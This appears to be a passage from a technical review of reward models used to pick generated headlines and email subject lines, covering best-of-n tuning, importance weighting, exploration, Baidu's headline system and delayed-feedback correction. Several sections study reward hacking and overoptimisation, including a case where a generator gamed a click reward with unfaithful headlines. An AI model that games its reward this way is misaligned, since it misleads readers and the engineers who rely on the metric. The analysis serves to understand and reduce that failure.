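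Khalaf and colleagues introduced Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of candidates random. For each prompt, the system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many candidates and picks the one with the highest score. The results almost match the theoretically ideal trade-off between proxy reward and distance from the generator, which requires too much computation to find directly. This lets engineers adjust one continuous setting, μ, instead of both n and λ. The method does not prevent reward hacking by itself. In the team's experiments, true reward eventually fell as μ increased, much as it did with best-of-n.

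HedgeTune, from the same paper, finds the setting for any of these methods. It takes a sample of candidates with both proxy scores and true values, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and solves for the point where a small increase in selection no longer changes the average true value. For best-of-n, that means solving:

∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + n ln u) u^(n−1) du = 0

In the worked example, the solution is about 8.3, which rounds to the correct answer, eight. Khalaf and colleagues also applied the three selection methods to small reward models trained on a gold model's preferences, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. When true reward rose and then fell, tuning found settings near the peak. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was to ignore the proxy and use the generator's ordinary output.

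These repairs all leave the reward model and the generator unchanged, so a team can try them quickly and reverse them easily. But tuning any of them requires the true values of a sample of candidates from across the score range, including the top. In the experiments, those values came from a gold model, an answer key or an accurate simulator. A company that relies on clicks has to show the candidates to users to get them. At a click rate of 1%, it would take about 150,000 sends in each group to reliably detect that top-scoring lines do 10% worse than random ones. Nextdoor could reach that number by pooling sends across many posts, but if true value means return visits rather than clicks, it would also have to wait for users to return.

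## The view that the reward model learned from the wrong candidates

A reward model can also fail because it learned from one kind of candidate and has to judge another. In Nextdoor's best-of-5 test, the model had to choose among ChatGPT's lines alone, but it had trained on pairs of one rule-based line and one ChatGPT line. A model that had learned only to recognise the two styles and prefer the rule-based one would have been right on about 60% of these mixed pairs and no better than chance among ChatGPT's lines. Nextdoor's model had learned more than that, since it sometimes chose ChatGPT's line in a mixed pair and was usually right when it did, but we can't tell how much more from its accuracy on those pairs.

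Gao and colleagues likewise attributed the decline in their curves mainly to answers unlike the training data. If they were right, reducing the number of candidates limits the problem without fixing its cause, and better training pairs would let the same selector choose well from more candidates.

The training data can cover the wrong candidates because companies change the generator but keep the old comparisons, or because only the candidates the selector picks get any feedback.

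### Why accuracy on old pairs does not carry over

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on data like its training data and how well it predicts them on the current generator's output. According to the book, a model with high accuracy on held-out pairs can still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts.

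Suppose a reward model is right on 70% of ordinary pairs but only 30% of pairs in which both subject lines are questions. The old generator rarely wrote questions, so these pairs made up 2% of the data, and held-out accuracy is 69.2%. With a new generator, they make up 60% of pairs. Accuracy falls to 46%, even though the reward model and the readers' tastes have not changed.

In general, let W be the largest factor by which any kind of pair has become more common. If readers' preferences have not changed, then:

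error on new pairs ≤ W × error on old pairs

In the example W is 30, so the bound is far above 100% and rules nothing out. Nextdoor's error on old pairs was about 33%, so the bound would become useless once some kind of pair was three times as common as in the old data. If the old data contained no pairs of some kind, W is infinite. A larger test set of old pairs does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the old error more precise.

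Such failures do occur on real datasets, though their cause is harder to identify. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models on preference datasets they had not learned from, and found that improvements on the original dataset did not always carry over. But the datasets differed in their prompts, the source and length of their responses, and their labelling rules, so the result cannot show that unfamiliar candidates alone caused the failures.

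### Reweighting the old pairs

If a team knows how likely each generator is to write a given text, it can make the old pairs count as if the new generator had written them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this by multiplying each pair's loss by an importance weight ρ. For a winner w and a loser l:

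L = −(1/N) Σ ρ log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

ρ = [π_new(w | x) × π_new(l | x)] / [π_old(w | x) × π_old(l | x)]

Here π(w | x) is the probability that a generator writes w for the post x. If the new generator writes the winner three times as often as the old one did, and the loser twice as often, the pair gets a weight of 6. If the readers are the same, the probability that they prefer w to l appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. On average, the weighted loss over old pairs equals the unweighted loss over new ones.

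Ackermann and colleagues show that the correction can matter even with unlimited data. If a reward model is too simple to be right everywhere, training concentrates its errors where pairs are rare. The model that best fits the old generator's candidates is then usually not the one that best fits the new generator's. A reward model flexible enough to represent readers' preferences exactly would not have this problem, given enough old data of every kind.

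They tested the method on generators that changed during training. In each experiment, they trained a generator against a reward model using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, or GRPO, a related one. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrained the reward model on the original labelled pairs with new weights, without collecting more labels. An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences and judged how often the final answers beat a set of reference answers.

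| Generator and task | No retraining | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains were large for summaries and modest for the chatbot. The first row averages three runs, and the others are single runs.

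The weights may account for less of the improvement in the table than they appear to. Training penalises a generator for moving too far from a reference version of itself, and whenever Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model, they also replaced this reference with the current generator. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Replacing the reference but keeping the original reward model won 67.5%, achieving about two-thirds of the full method's gain over ordinary PPO.

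The team also raised each weight to the power 0.001 so that a few very large weights would not dominate the training. This turns a weight of 1,000 into 1.007. Even a weight of e¹⁰⁰, which is possible when the ratio covers two whole texts, becomes only 1.11. The reward model was therefore retrained on nearly the same data as before. The experiment is good evidence for the whole procedure but weak evidence for importance weighting itself.

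Nextdoor could not have used this method for its best-of-5 test because its data contained no pairs of two ChatGPT lines to weight more heavily. Ackermann and colleagues also note that the method needs the old generator's probability for every training text. A company that has lost the old model, or that used several, may not have those probabilities.

Even when the weights are available, large ones increase the number of pairs needed. The team's bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. If the largest weight doubles, keeping the same guarantee takes about four times as many pairs.

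### Retraining on fresh candidates

The alternative is to label candidates from the current generator. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this can help more than adding old pairs. In its bound, the reward model's error on new output depends on its training error and on a coefficient for how poorly the training data covers that output. More old pairs reduce only the training error, while pairs closer to the new output also improve the coverage.

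Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much repeated relabelling helps. In each of four rounds, the current generator wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. They then trained a new reward model of 70 or 160 million parameters, and trained a 410-million-parameter generator against it. They ran most versions of the experiment eight times.

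With the first round's reward model, the gold score rose and then fell below zero once the generator had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed above zero at that distance. Training on all the pairs from every round worked best. Training on only the newest pairs, or on a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds, was somewhat worse but still much better than stopping after the first round.

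The version with only the newest pairs is the most informative for this view. It trained the reward model on the same number of pairs in every round, so a larger dataset cannot explain its improvement over the first round. It probably improved because the pairs came from a more recent generator. Keeping all the pairs worked better still, which suggests that quantity also matters. A company that replaces its generator should therefore collect new comparisons and keep the old ones.

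Fresh candidates reduced overoptimisation in this experiment, mostly in the first three rounds, but some remained after the fourth. The gold model both supplied the labels and defined true value, so a wrong target cannot explain what remained.

Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting each round from the original generator was most reliable. Generators that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. A best-of-n selector with a frozen generator avoids this problem, because a bad reward model does not change what the generator produces, and replacing the bad model immediately removes its effect.

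### Does the reward model have to match the generator?

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on this question. They built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, and checked whether its scores predict performance in use. To test selection, they had the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt and had 113 reward models each pick one. They also used 17 reward models to train the same generator with PPO.

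The next table shows the reward models trained for one pass at the same learning rate. The scores are averages over tasks such as mathematics, programming and factual questions. The two columns cover different sets of tasks, so only scores in the same column are comparable. Without PPO, the generator averaged 54.1 on the second set.

| Model that the reward model started from | Preference data | Selection (best-of-16) | Training (PPO) |
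|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT, same as the generator | Tulu | 53.6 and 53.0 | 59.5 and 60.3 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu SFT | Both | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Both | 56.4 and 55.7 | 54.5 and 55.8 |

When used to train a generator, reward models that started from Llama Instruct, a different model from the generator, gave at most 2.3 points of improvement, compared with 5 or 6 for most of the others. But the same Llama-based reward models were the best at selecting among candidates. A team that only selects can therefore use the strongest reward model available, largely regardless of which model it started from.

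The preference data affected selection. With the same starting model, training on Tulu data gave a score of about 53, while training on Skywork data gave 49.2. The Tulu data includes answers from the generator itself, which fits the view that a reward model should learn from the candidates it will judge. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause of the gap.

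Another result suggests that a reward model often doesn't need experience with the exact generator whose answers it ranks. The benchmark's answers came mostly from language models other than Tulu, yet across all 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance at choosing among Tulu's answers. Some of those reward models were very poor, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a weak generator, because stronger ones produced answers too similar in quality to separate good selectors from bad ones. Five subject lines for the same post are probably more like the stronger generators' answers.

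On 977 prompts with answers from eight language models, reward models also ranked the output of the model they had started from slightly higher than other reward models did. When a pool contains candidates from several generators, a selector built on one company's model could therefore favour that company's candidates for reasons unrelated to readers.

### Rejected candidates leave no evidence

The second fault can develop even if the generator never changes. The log contains results only for subject lines that the selector sent. Feedback therefore corrects the selector when it overrates a line, because the line is sent and few people click, but not when it underrates a line, because nobody sees it.

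Banks have the same problem with loans, since they learn whether an applicant would have repaid only if they approve the loan. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) shows that a model that gets feedback only on the cases it accepts can keep wrongly rejecting a group of cases indefinitely, even as new feedback keeps arriving.

In a headline system, each candidate is new, so a lasting error applies to a style rather than a single candidate. Suppose the reward model scores subject lines that quote a neighbour too low. The selector rarely sends them, so the next training set contains few examples, and most of those come from posts where the other candidates scored even lower. The new reward model then has little data to correct the error, and the selector's bias carries over from one version to the next. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes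 the same closed loop in recommender systems.

A pairwise reward model loses even more information, because a training pair needs click data for both candidates. If the selector sends only its top-ranked candidate for each post, the log contains no pairs from the same post. The team could compare candidates from different posts, but differences in how appealing the topics are would distort the result.

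### Correcting for what the selector showed

If the selector sometimes shows other candidates, and the system records how likely each one was to appear, the team can correct for unequal exposure. The standard method is inverse propensity scoring, which divides every click by the propensity of the candidate that received it. Let p(a) be the propensity of candidate a and v(a) its true click rate. For each send, record 1/p(a) if the system showed a and the reader clicked, and 0 otherwise. The system shows a with probability p(a), and readers then click with probability v(a), so the average recorded value is:

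p(a) × v(a) × 1/p(a) = v(a)

Averaging the recorded values over all sends therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the click rate that a would have if everyone saw it.

For example, suppose a system makes 10,000 sends. It shows A 9,500 times and gets 475 clicks, and shows B 500 times and gets 30 clicks. A training set that simply counts successes contains nearly 16 times as many for A. The weighted estimates reverse the order:

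A: (475 / 0.95) / 10,000 = 5%

B: (30 / 0.05) / 10,000 = 6%

However, B's estimate rests on only 30 clicks and has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. This is larger than the one-point lead, so the data is not enough to tell which line is better. If the system had shown each line 5,000 times and found the same click rates, the lead would have had a standard error of about 0.46 points and would have been fairly convincing. Weighting corrects the bias from unequal exposure but does not recover the precision lost by rarely showing B.

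In this example the weighted estimates are just ordinary click rates. The weighting changes the estimates when the selector shows different lines to different types of user. Suppose 1,000 frequent users click on either line 10% of the time and 1,000 occasional users click on either line 2% of the time. The selector shows B to half of the frequent users but only a tenth of the occasional ones, and shows A to the rest. On average, B gets 52 clicks from 600 sends, or 8.7%, and A gets 68 from 1,400, or 4.9%. B looks better only because a larger share of its readers are frequent users. Dividing each click by the line's propensity for that type of user, then averaging over all 2,000 users, gives 6% for both lines.

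The same idea can estimate how well a new selector would do before anyone uses it. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the general formula for N logged sends:

V(π) = (1/N) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)] rᵢ

Here rᵢ is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the new selector would show the same candidate in the same situation. The ratio is an importance weight, like the one for old and new generators.

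These ratios are hard to use with generated text because a language model can write so many different sentences that the new system may never repeat a logged one. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) addresses this by accounting for the similarity between sentences when calculating the weights. A click on one subject line can then inform the estimate for a similar one, but only to the extent that the similarity measure reflects what readers respond to.

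### A propensity of zero

The formula fails for the most common kind of selector, which always sends the candidate it ranks highest. That candidate has a propensity of 1, and every other candidate has a propensity of 0. The other candidates never appear in the log, so they have no clicks to reweight, and calculating their weights would require dividing by zero.

The calculation may still produce an answer, which makes the problem easy to miss. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the formula leaves out exactly the reward a new selector would get from candidates with zero propensity, in effect treating each of them as worth zero. When a click counts as 1, zero is the worst possible value, so a new selector looks worse the more often it would choose something the old one never showed. This gives the old selector an unfair advantage in any comparison based on its own log.

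With other reward scales, the error can run in the opposite direction. In an example by Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards range from −1 to 0, a good selector earns −0.1, and a bad one earns −0.7. If 60% of the bad selector's choices are candidates that never appear in the log, each with a true reward of −1, the formula leaves out their contribution of −0.6 and estimates the bad selector's reward at −0.1, the same as the good one's. Because this error is bias, collecting more data, capping large weights or penalising high variance would not help.

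Sachdeva and colleagues compare three partial repairs:

- The new selector can choose only among candidates that the old one might have shown. This is safe, but it rules out any better candidate that the old one always rejected.
- A model can estimate the missing rewards. For headlines, this means relying on a reward model for exactly the candidates it has no evidence about.
- The team can consider only new selectors that rarely choose unsupported candidates. This worked particularly well in their experiments, but it keeps the new system close to the old one.

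None of these repairs produces a click on a rejected headline. For that, some users have to see it.

### What exploration costs

The simplest way to get evidence on rejected candidates is to show them at random to a small share of users, much as Nextdoor did with its control groups. If a system sends the top-ranked candidate 95% of the time and picks one of five candidates at random the other 5% of the time, each of the other four has a 1% chance of being sent (its propensity). The loss in clicks can be small. If the top-ranked candidate's click rate is 6% and the five candidates average 5%, the random sends reduce the overall rate by 0.05 percentage points, or less than 1% of all clicks.

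Random exploration also reveals little about each post. With 600 sends for an average Nextdoor post, each rival would get six. At a click rate of 1%, a given rival would have only about a 6% chance of getting any clicks. Over thousands of posts, exploration on this scale can show that the reward model underrates quotations, but it cannot find the best line for one post.

*Online Matching* (2023) reports an experiment in which a recommender system explored a large collection of new videos on real traffic and lost only 0.05% of overall engagement. A headline system might lose more or less, depending on how bad its rejected candidates are.

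A team can learn more from the same traffic by choosing which candidates to compare. In a duelling bandit, the system repeatedly picks two candidates, finds out which one users prefer, and uses the result to choose the next pair. For email subject lines, each duel means sending one line to one random group of users and the other line to another. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the system should pick comparisons whose outcome is both uncertain and relevant to future choices.

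Asghari, Chute and colleagues tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). Their generator wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks inside the reward model predicted the winner of every possible pair. The system sent the pair where these predictions varied most to be labeled. This typically avoided pairs such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a label would have provided almost no information. After every 64 labels, the system updated both the reward model and the generator.

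This system needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match one that had collected 200,000 from the original generator before training. Part of the gain came from updating the models continually, since a version that updated continually but used random pairs also beat the one that collected all its labels first. Both changes address stale training candidates.

The labels in this experiment came from a large reward model that simulated human choices, and each was available immediately. Clicks are much harder to collect. If every comparison needed 300 sends, Nextdoor's minimum for a post, 20,000 comparisons would take 6 million sends. Choosing informative pairs would therefore matter even more, but a team would also have to judge whether Asghari and colleagues' tenfold reduction in labels would hold despite the noise in real clicks.

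Another method, Thompson sampling, decides how often to explore from the evidence collected so far. For each candidate, the system keeps a probability distribution over possible click rates. Before each send, it draws one value at random from every distribution and shows the candidate with the highest draw. Candidates with little evidence have wide distributions, so they sometimes have the highest draw even when their average is lower. As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow and the weaker candidates appear less often.

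In the example with A and B, a system that began with no prior information about either line would now show B on about 86% of sends. This would quickly establish whether B's lead is real. However, the propensities change after every update, so reweighting the log later requires recording them at each send. Thompson sampling also depends on quick results because it can't learn from return visits that have not happened yet.

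An ordinary live test can make any of these methods look useless. Su and colleagues point out that when a recommender explores new videos for one group of users, the successful ones become available to the other group too. Both groups benefit from the exploration, but only one is used to test the videos that fail. The same problem occurs in a headline system if clicks from the exploring group retrain a reward model that serves everyone.

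To prevent this, Su and colleagues divided the videos as well as the users of a large short-video platform, so that each group of users could see only its own share of the videos. Exploration more than doubled the number of videos that reached 100 positive interactions within a week of leaving the exploration programme, and about 50% more videos reached much higher levels within three months. In a separate experiment, removing part of the video collection reduced the number of satisfied daily users, and the loss grew over four weeks. Together, the experiments suggest that exploration benefits users in the long run, although the benefit could be much larger or smaller for headlines.

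*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) studies a simpler design in which both groups see the same items but each group's model learns only from that group's users. This design suits headline selectors well, but each model has less data than it would after a full launch, so a short test may understate how well both models would eventually perform.

### Baidu's headline system

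GESE, a system at the Chinese internet company Baidu, combines a learned reward model with live exploration. It generates several headlines for each item in a news and video feed with about 100 million daily users, then chooses which headline each user sees (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*).

The generator is a version of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model. Baidu first trained it on 30,000 examples to write a list of different headlines at once. The team then trained a pointwise reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss on 8 million pairs of headlines from its logs. In each pair, one headline had a significantly higher click rate than the other. Besides the meaning of the text, the reward model uses features such as length and punctuation.

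This reward model provides one part of the reward in a second stage of training, in which the generator learns by reinforcement learning, and never chooses a headline for a user. The other parts favour headlines that are faithful to the item, suitable in length, and different from the original and from each other. When the team removed the faithfulness part, the average predicted click score rose from 11.38 to 12.79, while a measure of whether the item supports its headline fell from 80.17 to 47.32. The team calls this reward hacking. The offline test cannot show whether the logs contained too few misleading headlines for the reward model to learn that readers dislike them, or whether readers really do click on them.

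The live system starts with Thompson sampling among the new headlines and the original one. A new headline stays in the rotation as long as one of these conditions holds:

- It has not yet had a minimum number of views.
- It is ahead of the original, but the probability that it is really better is still below a set threshold, and it has not used up its maximum number of views.
- It is behind the original, but the probability that it is really worse is still below a set threshold, and it has not used up its maximum number of views.

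Otherwise the system stops exploring that headline and either adopts it as the winner or drops it permanently. The minimum protects a headline from a few unlucky early results, and the maximum limits how much traffic it can waste. A permanently dropped headline again has a propensity of zero, but the system drops it after collecting clicks on it, whereas an ordinary selector rejects most candidates on a prediction alone.

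Once the headlines have enough data, a neural network takes over. It predicts clicks from the headline and the user's interests, age, education and other characteristics, so different users can see different headlines. Exploration gives this network clicks on headlines that a selector without exploration might never have shown.

Baidu compared four versions with the original headlines in a live test:

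| Version | Click rate | Effective impressions | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator after the first stage, no selection | −1.50% | not reported | not reported |
| The same generator with live exploration | +1.37% | +0.18% | +0.33% |
| Fully trained generator with live exploration | +2.28% | +0.53% | +0.60% |
| Full GESE, with the neural network | +2.57% | +0.79% | +0.87% |

Adding live selection to the basic generator made the largest change, 2.87 percentage points. As at Nextdoor, generated text did worse than the original without a selector and better with one. Improving the generator added another 0.91 points, and the neural network added 0.29. Chen and colleagues at Baidu give no confidence intervals and do not say how long the test ran, so the smallest of these differences may be due to chance.

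The test does not isolate the value of exploration, because adding live selection gave the system several headlines to choose from, let it keep the original when that was better, and supplied fresh clicks, all at once. Nextdoor achieved a similar reversal with a reward model trained in advance, so a better fallback could account for much of Baidu's gain. The last step replaced the whole selector and introduced personal data about users, so its 0.29 points could come from either change. It is also unclear which exploration method the test used, because the system description specifies Thompson sampling while the results refer to "UCB", an alternative that adds a bonus for uncertainty.

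To isolate the effect of exploration, Baidu would need two groups with the same generator, the same number of headlines and the same type of selector. Only one group would explore, and each selector would retrain on its own group's clicks. If missing feedback is the main problem, the exploring group should start slightly behind and overtake the other after a few rounds of retraining.

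## The view that late and sparse feedback corrupts the labels

Showing rejected candidates to some users helps only if the log then records the right winner. In many of the experiments behind the two previous explanations, this was guaranteed because the gold models made no labelling errors. Clicks, purchases and return visits are much less reliable. If users have not had time to respond, or so few respond that chance decides the comparison, the label can be wrong before any model is trained on it. Using fewer or fresher candidates would not fix this, because even a reward model that fit the labels perfectly would reproduce their errors.

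### Labels recorded too soon

Suppose a shop wants its messages to lead to purchases, and the delay before a purchase follows an exponential distribution with a mean of three days. Of the people who will eventually buy, the share who have bought within t days is:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−t/3)

This is 28% after one day and 90% after seven. The shop compares a new candidate that it sent yesterday with a rival that it sent a week ago:

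| Candidate | True purchase rate | Days since sending | Share of purchases recorded | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4% | 1 | 28% | 1.1% |
| Rival | 3% | 7 | 90% | 2.7% |

The older candidate appears to be far ahead, so the shop labels the pair backwards. Sending more messages would only make the wrong label look more certain. The recorded order becomes correct nearly four days after the new candidate goes out, and by then the label may already be in the training set. Whenever a system compares new candidates with older ones in this way, the error favours the older ones.

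The simplest fix is to send both candidates at the same time and compare them at the same age. After one day, the recorded rates would be 1.1% for the new candidate and 0.9% for the other, which is the correct order. Nextdoor's training pairs came from parallel groups, and most clicks come quickly, so delay probably had little effect on its labels.

Parallel groups are not enough if the wording changes how quickly people act. *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (Wang, Carrion and colleagues, 2022) raises this possibility for advertising at the Chinese retailer JD.com. For example, a line reading "Ends tonight" might lead 3% of readers to buy after an average of one day, while a plain description leads 4% to buy after an average of six. After one day, 1.9% of readers have bought after seeing the urgent line and 0.6% after seeing the plain description, which takes more than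 eight days to move ahead. A reward model trained on one-day labels would learn to favour urgency, even though urgency here only brings purchases forward.

Papers on text generation also use "delayed feedback" to mean feedback that arrives only once the whole text is finished. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) train Baidu's advertising generator using a predicted conversion rate that is available only at that point, so the training method has to assign credit to individual words. The LinkedIn system in Bodigutla's (2021) *High Quality Related Search Query Suggestions using Deep Reinforcement Learning* has both kinds of delay, because it rewards suggested searches for what users do later in the session and gives the generator that reward only at the end of each suggestion. A selector chooses among finished candidates, so only the wait for users affects it.

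### Estimating what has not happened yet

Purchases can take a month, so a reward model trained only on data for which every outcome has arrived would always be a month out of date. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) offers an alternative that most later work builds on, which is to fit two models jointly. One gives the probability p that a user will ever convert (take the desired action, such as a purchase). The other gives the rate λ at which eventual converters act, so their average delay is 1/λ. Both p and λ can depend on the user and the advertisement.

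A user who converted after d days contributes this likelihood:

p × λ exp(−λd)

A user who has not converted after e days contributes:

(1 − p) + p × exp(−λe)

The first term covers people who will never convert, and the second covers people who will convert later. Training chooses the parameters that maximise the total log-likelihood:

Σ over converted [log p + log λ − λd] + Σ over not yet converted log[1 − p + p exp(−λe)]

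When e is small, the last expression is close to log 1 = 0 whatever p is, so a recent silence counts for almost nothing. An old silence counts nearly as much as a definite "no". The same terms give the probability that a silent user will still convert:

p exp(−λe) / [1 − p + p exp(−λe)]

For the new candidate in the example, this is 2.9% after one day, not much below the original 4%, and 0.4% after a week. After training, the system keeps the model of p and discards the model of the delay.

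A simpler correction for a single candidate is to divide its recorded purchases by its effective number of sends, where each send counts as F of its age. With 10,000 sends each, the new candidate has 113 recorded purchases and 2,835 effective sends, which gives 4.0%. The rival has 271 purchases and 9,030 effective sends, which gives 3.0%. This restores the correct order, but the one-point lead has a standard error of about 0.42 points, compared with 0.26 if every purchase had arrived.

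The correction is accurate only if the delay curve is. If the shop assumed an average delay of 1.5 days instead of three, it would estimate 2.3% for the new candidate and 2.7% for the rival, and the label would again favor the wrong one. The shop cannot tell from early data alone which curve is right, because a candidate with few slow buyers and one with many very slow buyers look the same on the first day.

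Wang and colleagues at JD.com therefore estimate a separate curve for each version of an advertisement during the test. Their method assigns each click that hasn't yet led to a purchase a probability that it will, estimates the average delay from those probabilities and the purchase rate from the delay, then repeats these steps. Thompson sampling then allocates traffic according to the corrected rates. This suits advertisements with many clicks. A subject line with 600 sends and a purchase rate of 1% would produce about six purchases, far too few to estimate its own curve. A headline system would have to share one curve among many candidates, and the error would return if some wordings make people act sooner.

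Researchers also disagree about the shape of the delay distribution. Wang and colleagues found that an exponential distribution fitted JD.com's delays best, and they report that Chapelle reached the same conclusion at the advertising company Criteo. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, found that delays in public Criteo data looked closer to a Weibull distribution, in which the chance of converting can rise or fall with time, but their correction predicted better with exponential delays during the first month. In their tests, Chapelle's original model had trouble converging in the first two weeks and took about 21 times as long to fit as their approximation. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, avoided choosing a shape in advance.

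### Learning while the outcomes arrive

Later methods are designed for systems that retrain continuously. At Twitter, every ad entered the training data immediately as "not clicked", and again as "clicked" if a click arrived. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) calls the premature entries fake negatives. If the true click rate is p, the share of positive entries is b = p/(1 + p), so the system can recover the true rate as b/(1 − b). In a week-long live test, this correction raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 54% over uncorrected training, and a version that reweighted the examples raised it by 55%.

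That impressive gain may not carry over to choosing subject lines. An advertising system needs accurate probabilities to value an advertisement, but a selector only has to rank the candidates correctly. Since p/(1 + p) increases with p, converting b back into p never changes which of two candidates ranks higher. Delay harms a selector most when one candidate's outcomes are less complete than the other's, and this formula does not correct for that difference.

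Other methods use how long each outcome takes to arrive. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) trains separate models for conversions on day 1, day 2, days 3–7 and days 8–30, so the early models stay up to date while the later ones learn accurately from slow outcomes. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) predicts the value of sales rather than whether a user buys.

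*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), from Kuaishou, corrects a subtler error, which arises in learning the delay itself. Suppose that half of buyers buy on the day they click and half exactly a week later. If traffic is steady, today's purchases are an even mix of the two. If today's traffic is three times last week's, 75% of today's purchases are same-day ones, and a system that estimates the delay from them will make it too short. It will then treat the early data as nearly complete and underestimate the final rate. *TWICE* adjusts for this by weighting each possible delay by the number of conversions expected from clicks made that long ago. New clicks train the conversion model, while newly arrived conversions train only the delay model. In a live test, the method raised advertising revenue by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1%, and Kuaishou adopted it for all traffic. The gain is much smaller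 than Twitter's, but Twitter compared its method with no correction at all.

These models predict one advertisement's rate at a time. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to pairwise preferences. Each comparison's result arrives within a time limit with a known probability ρ, and the system treats a missing result as if the first candidate had not won. If A, the first candidate, really wins 60% of comparisons and half of the results arrive, A appears to win only 30%. Dividing each recorded win by ρ, as propensity weighting does for unequal exposure, restores the 60%. Discarding the missing results also restores it, provided that the chance of arrival does not depend on who won. If A's wins arrive 40% of the time and B's 60%, either method gives A only 50%. Slow-acting candidates produce this pattern, so the method needs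 a separate arrival probability for each kind of candidate.

### When chance picks the winner

Sparse feedback corrupts labels even if every outcome arrives at once. Nextdoor named a winner when one line's click rate differed from the other's by more than 10%. Suppose two lines have the same true click rate of 5%, an assumed figure. With 300 sends each, they average 15 clicks, and a result of 17 to 15 is enough to declare a winner. The table shows how often two equally good lines would cross the margin:

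| Sends per line | Average clicks per line | Pairs given a winner by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 78% |
| 3,000 | 150 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 10% |
| 30,000 | 1,500 | 0.5% |

The margin filters out little at 300 sends. It removes 22% of pairs with no true difference and about 18% of pairs in which one line is truly 20% better. Among the remaining pairs, a line with a true 20% advantage loses about a quarter of the time, and one with a 10% advantage loses more than a third of the time. The problem is worse for rarer outcomes. At a rate of 0.1%, similar to the reaction rate at Meta, more than half of pairs at 300 sends would have no positive outcomes on either side.

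Errors in the test labels can make a reward model look less accurate than it is. If 30% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect reward model would score only 70%. Nextdoor's model scored 66.85%, which at that error rate would mean it was really right about 92% of the time. The 30% is hypothetical, since nobody has published the error rate of Nextdoor's labels. The labels did contain some information, because ChatGPT's lines won 40% of the pairs, and random labels would have given them about half.

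A team can measure the error rate of its labels by testing some pairs again on new users. If a label is right with probability a, and errors in the two tests are independent, the tests agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 58% would mean labels are right about 70% of the time.

Random errors cancel out, which is a good reason to doubt that this noise ruins a reward model. If a quarter of labels are flipped at random, a style that really wins 60% of comparisons appears to win 55%, and with enough data the model will still learn to prefer it. But the advantage over 50% has halved, so learning it takes about four times as many pairs. Delay is more dangerous because its errors all go in the same direction, and more data does not remove them.

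Random errors also don't cancel out for anything that appears rarely in the training set. If 1,000 phrases have no effect on readers and each appears in 20 pairs, about 58 of them will win at least 14 of their 20 comparisons by chance. A flexible reward model can learn these chance wins as preferences and overrate candidates that contain the phrases. Best-of-n selection is more likely to find and pick an overrated candidate when it has many to choose from.

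### Giving reliable pairs more weight

Instead of treating every win alike, a team can give reliable pairs more influence. For example, 17 clicks against 14 from 300 sends each make it about 71% likely that the first line is better, if nothing else is known about the two. With 170 against 140 from 3,000 sends each, the probability is about 96%. An ordinary label records both results as a plain win. If q is the probability that A is better, the training loss can use it directly:

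L = −[q log σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − q) log σ(r(B) − r(A))]

With q near one half, the loss pulls the two scores together instead of pushing them apart.

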